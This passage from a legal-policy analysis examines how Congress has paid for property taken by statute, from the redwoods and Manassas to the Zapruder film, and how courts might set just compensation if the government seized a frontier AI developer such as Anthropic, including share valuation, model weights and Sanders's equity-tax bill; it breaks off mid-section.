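Congress had learned from the first taking that owners should not have to wait that long for all their money. In 1968 they could sue only in the Court of Claims. In 1978 Congress moved the cases to the local federal district court, let the government start them, and allowed it to deposit its estimate of the compensation as it would under the Declaration of Taking Act. Congress then appropriated $305 million, and the government deposited $300 million of it. The deposit saved about $18 million a year in interest at the statute's 6 percent rate.

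The 1978 statute also covered trees that loggers had already felled, which the law treats as personal property. The Declaration of Taking Act applies only to land and interests in land, so it would cover the data center's building but not necessarily its movable servers. A seizure statute could apply the deposit procedure to both.

### A battlefield in Virginia

Ten years later Congress used a statute to take land next to the Manassas battlefield and stop a developer from building a shopping mall there. The taking covered about 550 acres and cost as much as $134 million, according to the National Park Service.

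The owner had tried to raise the price while Congress debated. According to the National Park Service, the developer John "Til" Hazel decided that if Congress took the land, it would be an "expensive take", and his company kept building without a break. By the time President Ronald Reagan signed the law in November 1988, the developers had begun work on model homes, according to the American Historical Association. An immediate transfer stops the owner from changing the property after the law takes effect, but not while the bill is pending. The data center's owner could install more chips during those months, and the government would have to pay for them.

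Congress dealt with interest more carefully than it had for the redwoods. The 1988 law, which the National Park Service reprints, based the interest rate on the market yield of comparable federal debt and compounded interest quarterly. If the owners had neither settled nor sued within a year, the Interior Secretary could start the valuation case. That clause helps the Treasury because owners who are earning compound interest may delay settling or suing.

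### The Zapruder film

Abraham Zapruder's home movie of President John F. Kennedy's assassination became federal property on August 1, 1998, under a 1992 law on assassination records. The film was unique, and Zapruder's heirs and the Justice Department disagreed about its value by tens of millions of dollars. They agreed to let three arbitrators decide. In August 1999 the panel awarded the heirs $16 million by two votes to one, with the dissenting arbitrator valuing the film at much less.

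The arbitrators finished about a year after the taking, while the Penn Central settlement took more than four and a half years. A film is much simpler to value than a railroad, but the agreement to arbitrate also spared both sides an appeal. Arbitration shortened the heirs' wait for full payment but gave them no money in advance. A statute could combine arbitration with a deposit.

The heirs had chosen arbitration. If Congress imposed it, an owner who thought the award was too low could probably still sue for the shortfall, as the Supreme Court expected Monsanto to do over its pesticide data. A statute could instead let the owner choose between a quick, binding award and an ordinary lawsuit.

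### Setting the money aside

Money that Congress appropriates specifically for compensation stays in the Treasury until the agency pays it out, and a later Congress can cancel whatever the agency has not spent or committed. Escrow protects the owner better because a bank or another third party holds the money and releases it when a court or arbitrator makes an award.

The 1981 settlement with Iran, for example, placed $1 billion of Iran's money in a security account at a foreign bank to pay Americans who won their claims before a new tribunal. Iran had to refill the account whenever it fell below $500 million. The claimants needed that protection because Iran might have refused to pay, and American courts could have done little about it.

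The United States is a more reliable debtor, so escrow would mainly protect an owner against Congress changing its mind. If Congress put $150 million in escrow for the data center in case the award was high, and the government borrowed at 5 percent while the account earned 4 percent, the difference would cost the government $6 million over four years. Congress would also have to appropriate the whole $150 million at the start, whereas a deposit in court would require only $80 million. The owner could not spend the escrowed money during the case, as it could with a deposit. Escrow makes more sense when a private company will receive the property and owe the compensation, as the railway did in *Cherokee Nation*.

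The table compares these methods.

| Method | When the government gets the property | What the owner can rely on | Cost to the Treasury | Control by Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight condemnation | After payment, often years later | Keeping the property until the government pays | Little or no interest | Strong, because Congress can refuse to fund the purchase |
| Deposit in court | The day of the deposit | The government's estimate, in cash | Interest only on the excess | A price limit, which the agency head may misjudge |
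| 75 percent advance | As soon as the statute allows | Three-quarters of the government's figure, if the agency has the money | Interest on a larger unpaid balance | Strong if each payment needs a vote |
| Transfer by statute | The day the law takes effect | A later judgment, plus any deposit | Hard to predict | Congress chooses the property but not the price |
| Agreed arbitration | Depends on the statute | A faster final award | Less interest, but little chance to correct a high award | Weak once arbitration starts |
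| Dedicated appropriation | No direct effect | Money up to the stated amount | No extra cost until the agency pays | Strong, because Congress can cancel unspent money |
| Escrow | After someone funds the account | Money that Congress cannot easily withdraw | Borrowing costs and fees | Strong at the start, weak afterwards |

### How a cap can help or harm the owner

In 1927 Congress authorized a national arboretum in Washington, D.C., and allowed the Agriculture Secretary to spend up to $300,000 on land. The Secretary bought some plots and filed to condemn others in June 1929. A jury valued one group of owners' land at $62,407.21. By then the unpaid awards came to about $140,000, but only $75,000 of the appropriation was left. The Secretary asked Congress for more money, but Congress refused in February 1931.

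In the D.C. Circuit's *Miller v. United States* (1932), the owners wanted the court to dismiss the condemnation case. The government replied that the award gave it an option to buy the land whenever Congress found the money. The court accepted that an award above the cap did not make the condemnation void. But the owners could not count on being paid for any improvements they made, and the price would be years out of date by the time the government exercised the option. The court held that the government had to pay within a reasonable time or abandon the condemnation, and ordered the case dismissed.

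The cap helped these owners because the government had not yet taken their land, and they wanted to be free of the case. The D.C. Circuit contrasted them with the owner of a post office building in St. Paul. Congress had appropriated $480,000 for that building by name, and the government had already taken it. Another court had treated this as a pledge to pay the full price.

A cap on spending can delay full payment after a taking. In 1948 Congress told the Agriculture Secretary to buy private land in what is now the Boundary Waters Canoe Area, a wilderness in northern Minnesota, and later capped the total at $4.5 million. The department had almost reached the cap when a federal court awarded one owner more than was left. The department could not pay the whole award, and GAO's deputy head decided that it could not use the government's main fund for parkland either. *8/13/76 S1526 Boundary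 Waters Canoe Area Minnesota* (1976), a set of White House papers in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, shows that the department asked Congress for help in August 1975. The next summer Congress passed a bill that doubled the cap and let the department pay the award.

A cap may prevent a taking if the money runs out first, but an owner whose property has already been taken may have to wait for Congress to vote again before being paid. The agency can still immediately deposit whatever Congress has appropriated below the cap.

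### Keeping the Judgment Fund available

The Minnesota owner could not simply collect from the Judgment Fund, because agencies must pay for condemned land from their own appropriations. GAO's *Comments on Use of Permanent Judgment Appropriation To Pay Condemnation Judgment* (1986) restated that rule and acknowledged that the Fund had sometimes paid anyway.

Martin-Rolsky (1993), in *Beiderman v. United States*, gave GAO's reasons: an agency that plans to buy land can ask Congress for the money beforehand, and it should not avoid Congress's control by using the Fund. The memorandum dealt with a $16,000 settlement over land the government had mistakenly thought belonged to someone else. The Interior Department had to pay $5,000 for title because it had chosen to keep the land. The Fund could pay the other $11,000, which was for a road the government had built there by mistake.

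This obligation can last for decades. In 1896 the government condemned land in Illinois for a canal, paying $1 per lot and promising to maintain the bridges forever. It neglected the bridges from 1945 to 1970, and the state repaired 39 of them. Martin-Rolsky (1992), in *Illinois v. United States*, advised that the Fund could not pay a $4.75 million settlement for the repairs because the money was still part of the price of the land.

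The rule for inverse condemnation is less certain, and it matters more to the data center's owner. Martin-Rolsky wrote that GAO, which then approved payments from the Fund, decided those cases individually. GAO asked whether the agency had "forced" the owner to sue and whether a payment from the Fund would in effect enlarge the agency's budget. An agency that deliberately occupied a data center and waited for a lawsuit would fit that description. The Treasury might then tell the agency to pay from its own appropriation, even if that appropriation was far too small.

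That would be a harsh result, and the owner would have good arguments against it. The Supreme Court said in *Preseault* that the Judgment Fund pays Tucker Act judgments for takings, and a staff memorandum does not bind the courts. But a drafter can easily remove the doubt by following the Manassas statute, in which Congress pledged the full faith and credit of the United States to any judgment and named the Fund as the source of payment.

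The redwood statute is a better model when Congress also wants to pay something at the start. Under the *Conservation* title of the U.S. Code, the Judgment Fund pays judgments above the deposit. In 1985 Congress extended this to settlements and to final judgments on part of a claim, if the Attorney General certified that payment was in the government's interest. A court could therefore value the land first, and the owner could collect that amount while the parties argued about damage to neighboring land.

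With a clause like this, a $60 million appropriation for the data center would no longer put the rest of the owner's compensation at risk. The agency would deposit the $60 million on the first day, and if the court valued the building at $100 million, the Fund would pay the other $40 million with interest. GAO's worry about agencies spending without permission would apply less, because Congress itself would have chosen the building and agreed to pay the value the court set.

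## What would just compensation for a frontier AI developer be?

An appraiser can value a $100 million data center by checking what similar buildings and servers have sold for. A frontier AI developer is harder to value because such companies are rarely sold and a court would first have to decide what the government had taken. Congress could take all the shares, or take the company's assets and leave the shareholders with what remained. It could also let an agency copy the company's models, or run the company for a year or two and then return it. The award would be different in each case. Even a 1 percent disagreement about the value of a $1.5 trillion company comes to $15 billion, about seven times what the government paid for Penn Central's property, before adjusting for inflation.

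### What a buyer would pay

The usual measure of compensation is fair market value. In *United States v. Miller* (1943), the U.S. Supreme Court described it as what a willing buyer would pay in cash to a willing seller on the day of the taking. Under the Court's decision in *United States v. New River Collieries Co.* (1923), if the property has a market price at the time and place of the taking, that price is the compensation.

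Market value leaves out some things that the people in a takeover would care about. Justice Felix Frankfurter explained in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Kimball Laundry Co. v. United States* (1949) that compensation covers only value that one owner could transfer to another. The government would therefore owe a founder nothing extra for wanting to keep a dangerous technology in careful hands. Compensation also excludes the government's gain, so the government would owe only what the owners had lost, even if officials thought that running the company would prevent a disaster costing trillions of dollars.

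### The price of Anthropic's shares

A court valuing Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, could start from its public share price. Anthropic (2026) announced that it and some existing shareholders had sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, and trading began on November 19, 2026. Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reported that this price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion. That figure is "fully diluted", meaning it includes shares people could still acquire, for example through stock options, and it implies about 18 billion shares.

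Other published valuations use a smaller share count. On December 3, *Anthropic股价上涨6.3% 创上市以来新高* (2026), in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻, valued the company at $1.57 trillion with the shares at $118.855, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The same day, ABC Bourse's *Anthropic s'envole de plus de 9%* (2026) gave a value of nearly $2.2 trillion at $122.14 a share, which again implies 18 billion. The smaller count probably leaves out shares that have not been issued yet. A government taking the whole company would have to compensate option holders too, so the larger count is the better starting point. It is somewhat too high, because option holders must usually pay something for their shares.

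The table shows what all the shares would have cost at different moments. The opening and closing prices on the first day come from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026). The low and the November 30 close come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026). The last three prices come from 每日经济新闻's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

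| Moment in 2026 | Share price | Value of 18 billion shares | Value of 13.2 billion shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer price | $83.00 | $1.49 trillion | $1.10 trillion |
| First trade, November 19 | $111.50 | $2.01 trillion | $1.47 trillion |
| Close, November 19 | $97.17 | $1.75 trillion | $1.28 trillion |
| Low, week of November 23 | $73.85 | $1.33 trillion | $0.97 trillion |
| Close, November 30 | $106.45 | $1.92 trillion | $1.41 trillion |
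| Close, December 3 | About $121 | $2.18 trillion | $1.60 trillion |
| High, December 4 | $124.17 | $2.24 trillion | $1.64 trillion |
| 9:47 a.m., December 4 | $114.44 | $2.06 trillion | $1.51 trillion |

The shares first fell below the offer price on November 24, five days after the debut (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic shares fall below their $83 IPO price for the first time*). By the close on December 3, they were about 46 percent above it. A taking at that close would have cost about $685 billion more than one at the offer price if there were 18 billion shares, or about $500 billion more if there were 13.2 billion. Even with the lower count, the difference between the November low and the December 3 close is more than $620 billion, so the choice of date could change the award by more than $600 billion in less than two weeks.

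Even the time of day chosen for the valuation could change the compensation. On December 4 the price fell from $124.17 to $114.44 within 17 minutes of the market's opening. The total value of the 18 billion shares fell by about $175 billion, nearly three times what the Judgment Fund paid out from 2008 to 2025. A court could reduce the effect of such swings by averaging the price over several weeks, though the owners and the government would then argue about which weeks to use.

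### Is the share price the price of the company?

The shares in the offering were about 6 percent of the larger count, so their price may not be a good guide to the price of all the shares. The owners would point out that buyers usually pay more than the market price for a whole company because they gain control of it. Government lawyers could reply that hardly anyone could raise $2 trillion, and that the price would collapse if every shareholder tried to sell at once. The Court acknowledged in *Miller* that when property has not recently sold in significant amounts, its market value is "a guess by informed persons".

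Anthropic's structure makes control harder to price. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company organized by the founders holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. A trust holds another class of shares that lets it choose most of the directors. Neither class has economic rights. The government could therefore buy every share that investors own without gaining control of the board.

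To get control, the government would also have to take the founders' and the trust's shares. The founders might argue that a buyer would pay billions for theirs. If the company's charter prevented a sale, the government could answer that it owes almost nothing for the shares because they have no transferable value. Frankfurter's reasoning favors the government here, but a court might hesitate to find that control of such a company was worth nothing.

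The award would also overstate the net cost of a takeover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculated that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand in October. The public offering and a sale of shares to seven business partners, including Google and Nvidia, then raised about $118 billion before fees. If the government took all the shares, it would own a company with most of that cash. If it took only the models and data centers, the shareholders would keep the cash and the award should be smaller.

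### When talk of a seizure moves the price

Investors would react to a takeover bill before it came to a vote. They might buy shares in the hope of a generous award, or sell for fear of a low one. Courts try to remove both effects when they set compensation.

*Miller* concerned the California landowners who had to repay part of their deposit. The government was building a dam near Shasta and needed their land to move a railroad line that the dam would flood. Congress committed the government to the project in August 1937, and the government took the land in December 1938. The Court held that the owners were not entitled to compensation for any increase in value between those dates that came from the likelihood of the taking. A buyer who paid extra for that reason would only have been speculating about what the government could be made to pay.

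In *United States v. Cors* (1949), Justice Douglas wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court that the government should not have to pay a "hold-up value" created by its own emergency demand. Cors bought a 47-year-old tug from the Coast Guard for $2,875 in March 1942 and spent about $5,700 on repairs. The government requisitioned the boat that October to heat fuel oil for warships. The Court of Claims awarded its market value of $15,500. It found that $5,000 of this came from the wartime rise in harbor traffic and the government's need for boats, but did not separate the two, and the Supreme Court sent the case back.

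The principle covers losses as well as gains. In *United States v. Reynolds* (1970), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that a public project should neither raise nor lower the compensation for the property it requires. Suppose an AI developer's shares trade at $120 before anyone proposes a takeover and at $90 on the day Congress acts. If similar companies' shares fell 10 percent in the meantime, an expert might conclude that the developer's shares would have traded at $108 without the threat. With 18 billion shares, the extra $18 a share is worth $324 billion.

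A weakness of this method is that if Congress seemed ready to seize one frontier developer, investors would worry about the others, and the comparison companies' shares would fall too. Broader technology shares would be less affected but also less comparable.

The start of the excluded period is also unclear. In *Miller* the Court used the date of the project's final authorization. A statute that transferred the company immediately would authorize the project and complete the taking on the same day, so under a strict reading the price would still reflect months of rumors. The owners of a company whose shares had fallen would argue that the reasoning in *Reynolds* supports an earlier start date. They would have the better argument if officials had openly threatened the company, but a weaker one if only commentators had discussed a seizure.

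### Government customers

Part of a developer's value may come from selling to the government. A signed contract with the Defense Department would bring money to any buyer of the company, so a court should count it. Under *Cors*, the court should not count a price increase caused by the government buying up AI services in an emergency.

The exclusion is fairly narrow. Douglas gave the example that the government's need for cargo ships might indirectly raise the price of rowboats, but a court valuing a rowboat would deduct only the effect of government activity in the rowboat market. He also accepted that owners keep increases from a general rise in prices. An AI developer's owners would therefore keep the benefit of a worldwide boom in AI, even if the boom was one of the reasons Congress wanted the company. It would be difficult to separate the effect of that boom from the effect of the government's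 own buying, since the Court of Claims had not managed to do this even for a tug.

### Taking the assets and leaving the company

When the government takes a shop, it usually pays for the building but not for the lost customers, because the owner can reopen elsewhere. In *Kimball Laundry*, Frankfurter contrasted this with cases where a city had taken over a water company to run it. The owner could not profitably build a second set of pipes, so the city had taken the whole business and had to pay for its value as a going concern.

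An AI developer that lost its data centers but kept its models could rent computing elsewhere and would still have its customers. If it lost the models as well, its compensation would depend largely on whether the statute let it train new ones. A ban on competing with the government's new AI company would leave the developer's shareholders in much the same position as the owners of the waterworks.

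The owners could also claim for damage to what the government left behind. Under *Miller*, when the government takes part of a single property, compensation includes the value that part had because of its relation to the whole, but owners get nothing for harm to separate property nearby. The distinction could be worth hundreds of billions of dollars to an AI developer. Mowshowitz put Anthropic's commitments to buy computing at roughly $800 billion. If the government took the models and left those contracts, the company would still owe for computing it had much less use for. The owners would argue that the models and the contracts formed one business. The rule comes from cases about land, and it is uncertain how it would apply to a software company.

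### Model weights as property

A developer's most valuable asset may be its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training and uses to produce its answers. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that trade secret law is usually the only legal protection for weights. Copyright requires a human author, but weights come from a mathematical process. The Supreme Court recognized trade secrets as property in the *Monsanto* pesticide case, so the government would probably have to pay for taking weights.

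The amount would depend on what the government did with the model weights. If it published them, anyone could use them and the secret would be gone, so it would owe their full value. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly*, a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that would have forced tobacco companies to disclose their ingredients, although the two judges in the majority disagreed about the reason.

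If an agency made a copy and kept it secret, the company could go on selling its models. A court might then base compensation on what the agency would have paid for a license, much as it would under the 1910 act for the army's use of Krupp's gun patents. The owners could also claim compensation for the risk that the agency's copy would leak. That risk is real, but a court would need evidence of how much it reduced what a buyer would pay for the company.

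Frankfurter warned that owners of intangible property have a heavier burden of proof. A court assumes that land has value and needs evidence only of the amount, but the owner of an intangible gets nothing for it unless they can show that a buyer would pay for it.

This rule would be hard to apply to an unreleased model, because it has no customers or revenue and outsiders may not know how capable it is. The owners could present test results, the cost of training it and sales forecasts. Cost is weak evidence, because an expensive training run can fail. If the government had taken all the shares, the owners would also have to show that the share price did not already reflect the model's value, or they would be asking to be paid for it twice. But if the company had kept a major advance secret, the share price would be too low, and the owners would have a good reason to ask for more.

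### Computing contracts and staff

A contract to buy computing is valuable if prices have risen since the company signed it. Suppose a developer agreed to pay $10 billion for computing that would now cost $13 billion. If the government takes over the contract, it should pay about $3 billion for it. The U.S. Supreme Court used this approach in *Brooks-Scanlon* (1924), after the government took over a contract for a ship under construction. The contract price was far below the market price, and the customer could recover what its rights were worth on the day of the taking, not just the installments it had paid. If the developer's computing would now cost only $8 billion, the contract would reduce what a buyer would pay for the company by $2 billion.

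Other companies would have a harder time recovering compensation. In 1923 the Supreme Court denied compensation to Omnia, a firm with a contract to buy steel below the market price from a mill whose entire output the government had requisitioned. The Court reasoned that the government had taken the steel but not Omnia's contract. A business that had built its products on a seized developer's models would probably be in the same position.

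The law is less settled when the government cancels a contract instead of using it. In *King v. United States* (2025), the Federal Circuit refused to treat the elimination of pension rights as an automatic taking. *Brief of Prof. Richard A. Epstein and the Manhattan Institute* argues that the Supreme Court should review that decision because it contradicts *Lynch*, the 1934 case about soldiers' insurance. But the brief acknowledges that even the Federal Circuit accepted that the government must pay when it seizes intangible property for its own use or gives it to someone else.

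The company does not own its staff. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, a former technical worker at a frontier lab, writes that a handful of researchers can determine whether a lab stays at the frontier. Many are already rich, and California law lets them move freely to a competitor. Much of what they know is not written down, so the government could take every file and still be unable to build the next model.

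Frankfurter's discussion of good managers suggests how a court might treat this. He thought their past work could give a business momentum that a buyer would pay for, but that the momentum would fade unless the new managers kept up the effort. A private buyer of an AI developer would deduct something for the risk that researchers would leave, and so should a court. But the court should not deduct anything for researchers who would resign only because the government was taking over, because otherwise the seizure itself would reduce the compensation owed. The government could therefore pay full price for a research team and then lose it within months.

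### Running the company for a time

In November 1942 the army took over the Kimball family's laundry in Omaha to wash soldiers' uniforms. It kept most of the 180 employees and stayed until March 1946. The company had no other plant, so it stopped serving the public. A jury awarded rent of $70,000 a year and $45,776.03 for damage beyond ordinary wear. The trial judge would not let the jury consider the customers the company had lost.

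The Supreme Court agreed that rent was the right measure for the plant. The company had wanted the difference between the property's value when the army arrived and when it left, but that measure could give an owner nothing for three years' use if prices held steady. The Court also held, by five votes to four, that the government had to pay for the temporary loss of the company's customers. Douglas dissented, arguing that the army had never wanted the customers.

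One way Frankfurter suggested to value customers was to look for earnings above a normal return on the physical plant. The laundry had earned about $39,400 a year. The government's experts valued its plant at roughly $450,000, on which a 6 percent return would be $27,000, leaving about $12,400 that might have come from loyal customers. The company had valued the plant at about $650,000, on which the same return would leave almost nothing. Similarly, the more an AI developer's owners claimed for its chips and buildings, the less of its profit they could attribute to its models and customers.

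Temporary control could harm an AI developer much more than it would harm a laundry. A model that the government obtained would fall behind the frontier within about three months, by jhallard's estimate. If officials ran a developer cautiously for 18 months, its customers and researchers might leave for good. Under *Kimball Laundry*, the owners could recover what the customers would have contributed during those 18 months, but not compensation for losing them permanently. The owners' best reply would be that a seizure that ruins a company should not count as temporary.

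The government may also have to cover a company's losses while it controls the company. During a coal strike in 1943, it took possession of most of the country's coal mines, and their managers stayed on as its agents. The Pewee Coal Company lost $36,128.96 during about five months of federal control. The Court of Claims awarded it $2,241.26, the part of the loss due mainly to a wage increase the government had ordered. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the award in 1951 by five votes to four.

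The majority disagreed about the reason. Justice Hugo Black and three others thought that whoever runs a business gets its profits and bears its losses. Justice Stanley Reed, who supplied the fifth vote, would have made the government pay only for losses it caused. If an AI developer lost $2 billion during six months of federal control and would have lost $1.5 billion anyway, the government would owe $2 billion under Black's rule and $500 million under Reed's. Reed's rule is the safer prediction, because Black's opinion had only four votes. It also fits an AI developer's situation better, since much of the developer's spending may go into training models that the owners will get back.

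### The case for a low award

The government could argue that the developer's share price depends on freedoms it was never obliged to allow. Congress could require licenses for powerful models, limit their sale or order a pause in training. If it can impose these restrictions without paying compensation, the argument goes, the government should not have to pay for profits that depend on their absence.

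Two Supreme Court decisions give this argument some support. In 1942 the government closed nonessential gold mines to free miners and equipment for the war. The Court held in 1958 that the government owed the owners nothing, because it had not taken possession of the mines or used them. In *Twin City Power* (1956), the Court let the government take land beside the Savannah River without paying for its value as a site for generating electricity, because that value depended on the flow of a navigable river, which the federal government already controlled. Musser adds that courts have sometimes excused the government from paying when it acted in an emergency, and have given states more freedom to protect public health.

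The owners have a strong reply. In the gold mine case, the government wanted the mines shut, and the Court said that it had not taken them over or used them in 1942. A government that takes over an AI developer to use its models has done both. *Twin City Power* rests on an old federal right over navigable waters, and the government has no similar right over computing. A restriction severe enough to destroy the company's whole value might itself be a taking.

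The share price already reflects the risk of regulation. Suppose a developer would be worth $1.8 trillion if Congress left it alone and $600 billion under strict licensing, and investors think there is a 20 percent chance of strict licensing. They should value the company at about $1.56 trillion. If a court awarded $600 billion because Congress could have imposed strict licensing, it would be treating a 20 percent chance as a certainty, and the owners would lose $960 billion.

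The government's argument is much stronger if the restrictions already exist. If Congress had passed a licensing law for all developers several years before the seizure, for safety reasons, the share price would reflect it and the owners could not ask a court to add the lost value back. Friendly took the same view of the regulations that had weakened the railroads. But if Congress passed such a law a month before seizing one company, the owners could argue that it was the first step of the seizure and that, under *Reynolds*, the court should ignore its effect on the price.

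## How should a statute taking over an AI developer provide for payment?

The bill before Congress that comes closest to a federal takeover of AI developers would pay their owners nothing. In June 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders introduced S. 4825, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, which would make large AI companies give the Treasury half their equity as a tax. The government does not owe compensation for a valid tax. But if a court decided that the transfer was a taking, the Treasury could owe $750 billion for a single company.

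### A tax paid in shares

Under the bill, each company would issue new shares until the Treasury held half of every class. A company with 18 billion shares would issue another 18 billion and receive nothing for them. If it was worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders would keep their old shares, but the value of those shares would fall to $750 billion. The company would have to issue the new shares even if its charter did not allow it. If it handed over too few, the government's stake would rise to 60 percent.

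Because the rule applies to each class of stock, Anthropic would apparently have to give the Treasury a second founders' share and match the special shares that let a trust choose most of its directors. A company would also owe more whenever it later issued stock, although Sanders has called the tax one-time. For example, if it gave its employees a million shares, it would have to give the Treasury the same number.

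The tax would cover companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centers, computing equipment, large models or advanced robotics. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that it would reach Amazon, Nvidia, Microsoft and SpaceX as well as Anthropic and OpenAI. Companies with other businesses would have 90 days to separate them. A seven-member commission would vote the government's shares and choose directors, who could put worker welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of the other shareholders' profits. Sanders's Senate office says the fund would be worth $7 trillion (*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*).

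The bill has no clause on compensation, court review of the transfer, or what happens if a court strikes down part of it. In the findings, the drafters accuse a few "oligarchs" of having "essentially stolen" the work that trained their models, which suggests the drafters thought the owners deserved no payment. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) notes only that companies or their shareholders may challenge the bill's constitutionality.

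Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) described the bill as unlikely to pass a Republican Congress. The bill will lapse on January 3, 2027, but Democrats won the November elections and Sanders could reintroduce it.

### Is it a tax or a taking?

After Sanders previewed the bill in a newspaper article, the law professor Ilya Somin called the plan an uncompensated taking in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms*, published on The Volokh Conspiracy. Somin argued that stock is private property and that seizing half of a business is still a taking. The Supreme Court had found a taking even when a landlord had to accept a cable box on a small part of a roof. He thought calling the plan a "tax" made no difference, because otherwise the government could take over a house by demanding a tax payable in land-use rights.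 He also stressed that Sanders wanted control of the companies, which an ordinary tax does not provide.

Somin is right that the label does not settle whether a measure is a tax or a taking. But every tax takes property without compensation, so a court would need some way to tell the two apart. The best test Somin offered is whether control is transferred, though he did not say how much control must be transferred for a measure to count as a taking.

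In *Sharing the Algorithm*, the law professors Jeremy Bearer-Friend and Sarah Polcz, whose work inspired the bill, make the best case that it is a tax. They rely on *Leonard v. Earle* (1929), in which the Supreme Court let Maryland collect a tax in oyster shells. The Court reasoned that the state could have made oyster packers pay the same value in money, so taking shells instead made little difference to them. Bearer-Friend and Polcz add that issuing new shares does not confiscate the old ones but "simply dilutes their value".

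The point about dilution is weak, because a shareholder whose 2 percent of a company becomes 1 percent has lost as much as one who hands over half of their shares. The oyster case is better support, but it raises the question of whether Congress could demand half of a company's value in cash. The Constitution requires "direct" taxes to be divided among the states by population, which would be unworkable for a tax on a few companies. Sanders's bill calls the charge an excise on AI activity, but the amount depends only on who owns the company. Bearer-Friend and Polcz concede that their tax would probably resemble a property tax in economic effect, though they think the scope of the direct-tax rule is uncertain.

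Bearer-Friend and Polcz call fungibility the most substantial hurdle. On one reading of *Eastern Enterprises*, the 1998 case about retired miners' health care, a general demand for interchangeable assets such as cash is a tax, while a demand for a specific asset is a taking. They reply that financial markets often treat publicly traded stock as equivalent to cash. This argument is reasonable for a hundred shares of Anthropic, which anyone can sell in seconds, but much less convincing for half of the company and the seats on its board, which nobody can buy on an exchange. It does not help with companies whose shares do not trade.

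The bill's breadth does support Bearer-Friend and Polcz's position, since taxes usually fall on a broad group and takings on particular owners. But their article did not envision a controlling stake, and half of the votes is very close to one. *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, which they published after Sanders introduced the bill, still defends the 50 percent rate.

A court would more likely than not call this bill a taking, mainly because of the control it transfers. Congress could make that ruling less likely by setting the tax in dollars, at a lower rate, and letting companies choose whether to pay in cash or stock. It could also drop the stock altogether. Osmonbekov (2026) described a House proposal for an excise tax on major AI companies' revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process. The rate would rise automatically with unemployment. Owners could object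 to the cost of that tax but would have little basis for calling it a taking.

### If the tax turned out to be a taking

If a court agreed with Somin after the Treasury had received half of the $1.5 trillion company, the owners could claim $750 billion, plus any damage to the half they kept. The bill does not mention the Tucker Act, and under *Preseault* a general wish to avoid paying does not remove their right to sue. If the whole company's value fell to $1.2 trillion because investors expected the new directors to sacrifice profits, the owners' half would be worth $600 billion, and they would have lost $900 billion in total.

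The sovereign wealth fund could not easily cover this. The bill would authorize Congress to spend up to 5 percent of the fund's value each year on direct payments to the public and on needs such as health care and housing. For this company's shares, that is at most $37.5 billion a year, just enough to pay 5 percent interest on a $750 billion debt. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?* (Avi-Yonah 2026) adds that AI companies do not typically pay dividends, so the government might have to sell shares to raise any money.

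A judge might therefore cancel the transfer instead of making the Treasury pay for it. Brennan's warning in footnote 36 of the 1974 decision supports this, because a Congress that thought it was collecting a tax had plainly not agreed to a purchase. But the tax label could delay the owners' lawsuit, because the Anti-Injunction Act bars most suits to stop the collection of a tax. A company might have to hand over the shares first and then seek a refund.

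Congress could prevent much of this uncertainty with one sentence stating whether, if a court found a taking, the Treasury must return the shares or keep them and pay compensation.

### Voluntary stakes

President Trump has suggested that the government get shares by agreement. On June 5, 2026, he said the government might take stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had already proposed the idea to officials. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) described a version in which each leading company would contribute 5 percent of its equity. Anthropic and the White House had not discussed a stake by early July, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026). The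 Congressional Research Service found that nobody had published details of Trump's plan by the end of July.

A company that freely gives the government shares has no claim for compensation. But Huddleston and DeHaven (2026), in *Government Ownership Isn’t the Answer to AI Anxiety*, doubted that these deals would be on ordinary market terms, because the government also awards federal contracts, enforces antitrust law and approves data centers. They noted that the administration already held stakes in more than 20 companies without clear government-wide authority from Congress. If an official threatened to cancel a developer's contracts unless it gave up shares, the developer could argue that it never consented, but this would be hard to prove if it had signed an agreement that called the gift voluntary.

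Shareholders might object even if managers did not. Five percent of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $75 billion, and directors who gave that away would have to show that the company got something in return. The most obvious benefit would be lighter regulation, which is why Bearer-Friend and Polcz call such deals a form of corruption.

A 5 percent stake would not give the government control. Avi-Yonah would prefer a "golden share", a single share with special powers over the company's decisions, like the one the government holds in US Steel. Congress could also control developers without owning them. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, reported on the Ban Superintelligence Act, which would create a federal department to issue permits for work on advanced AI. The government would have no purchase price to pay under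 a permit law, although a company whose business the law destroyed might still claim a taking.

### Five ways to pay for a $1.5 trillion company

If Congress wanted to own a frontier developer outright and was willing to pay, it would have to decide when and in what form to pay. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) proposes waiting until investors have given up on the companies, when compensation would be low. (Sanders is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) It does not explain how the government would pay the owners. By December, investors valued Anthropic at more than its offering price.

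The table assumes that the company is worth $1.5 trillion on the day of the taking, that a court sets the price four years later, and that the government owes simple interest at 5 percent. The last two columns include interest.

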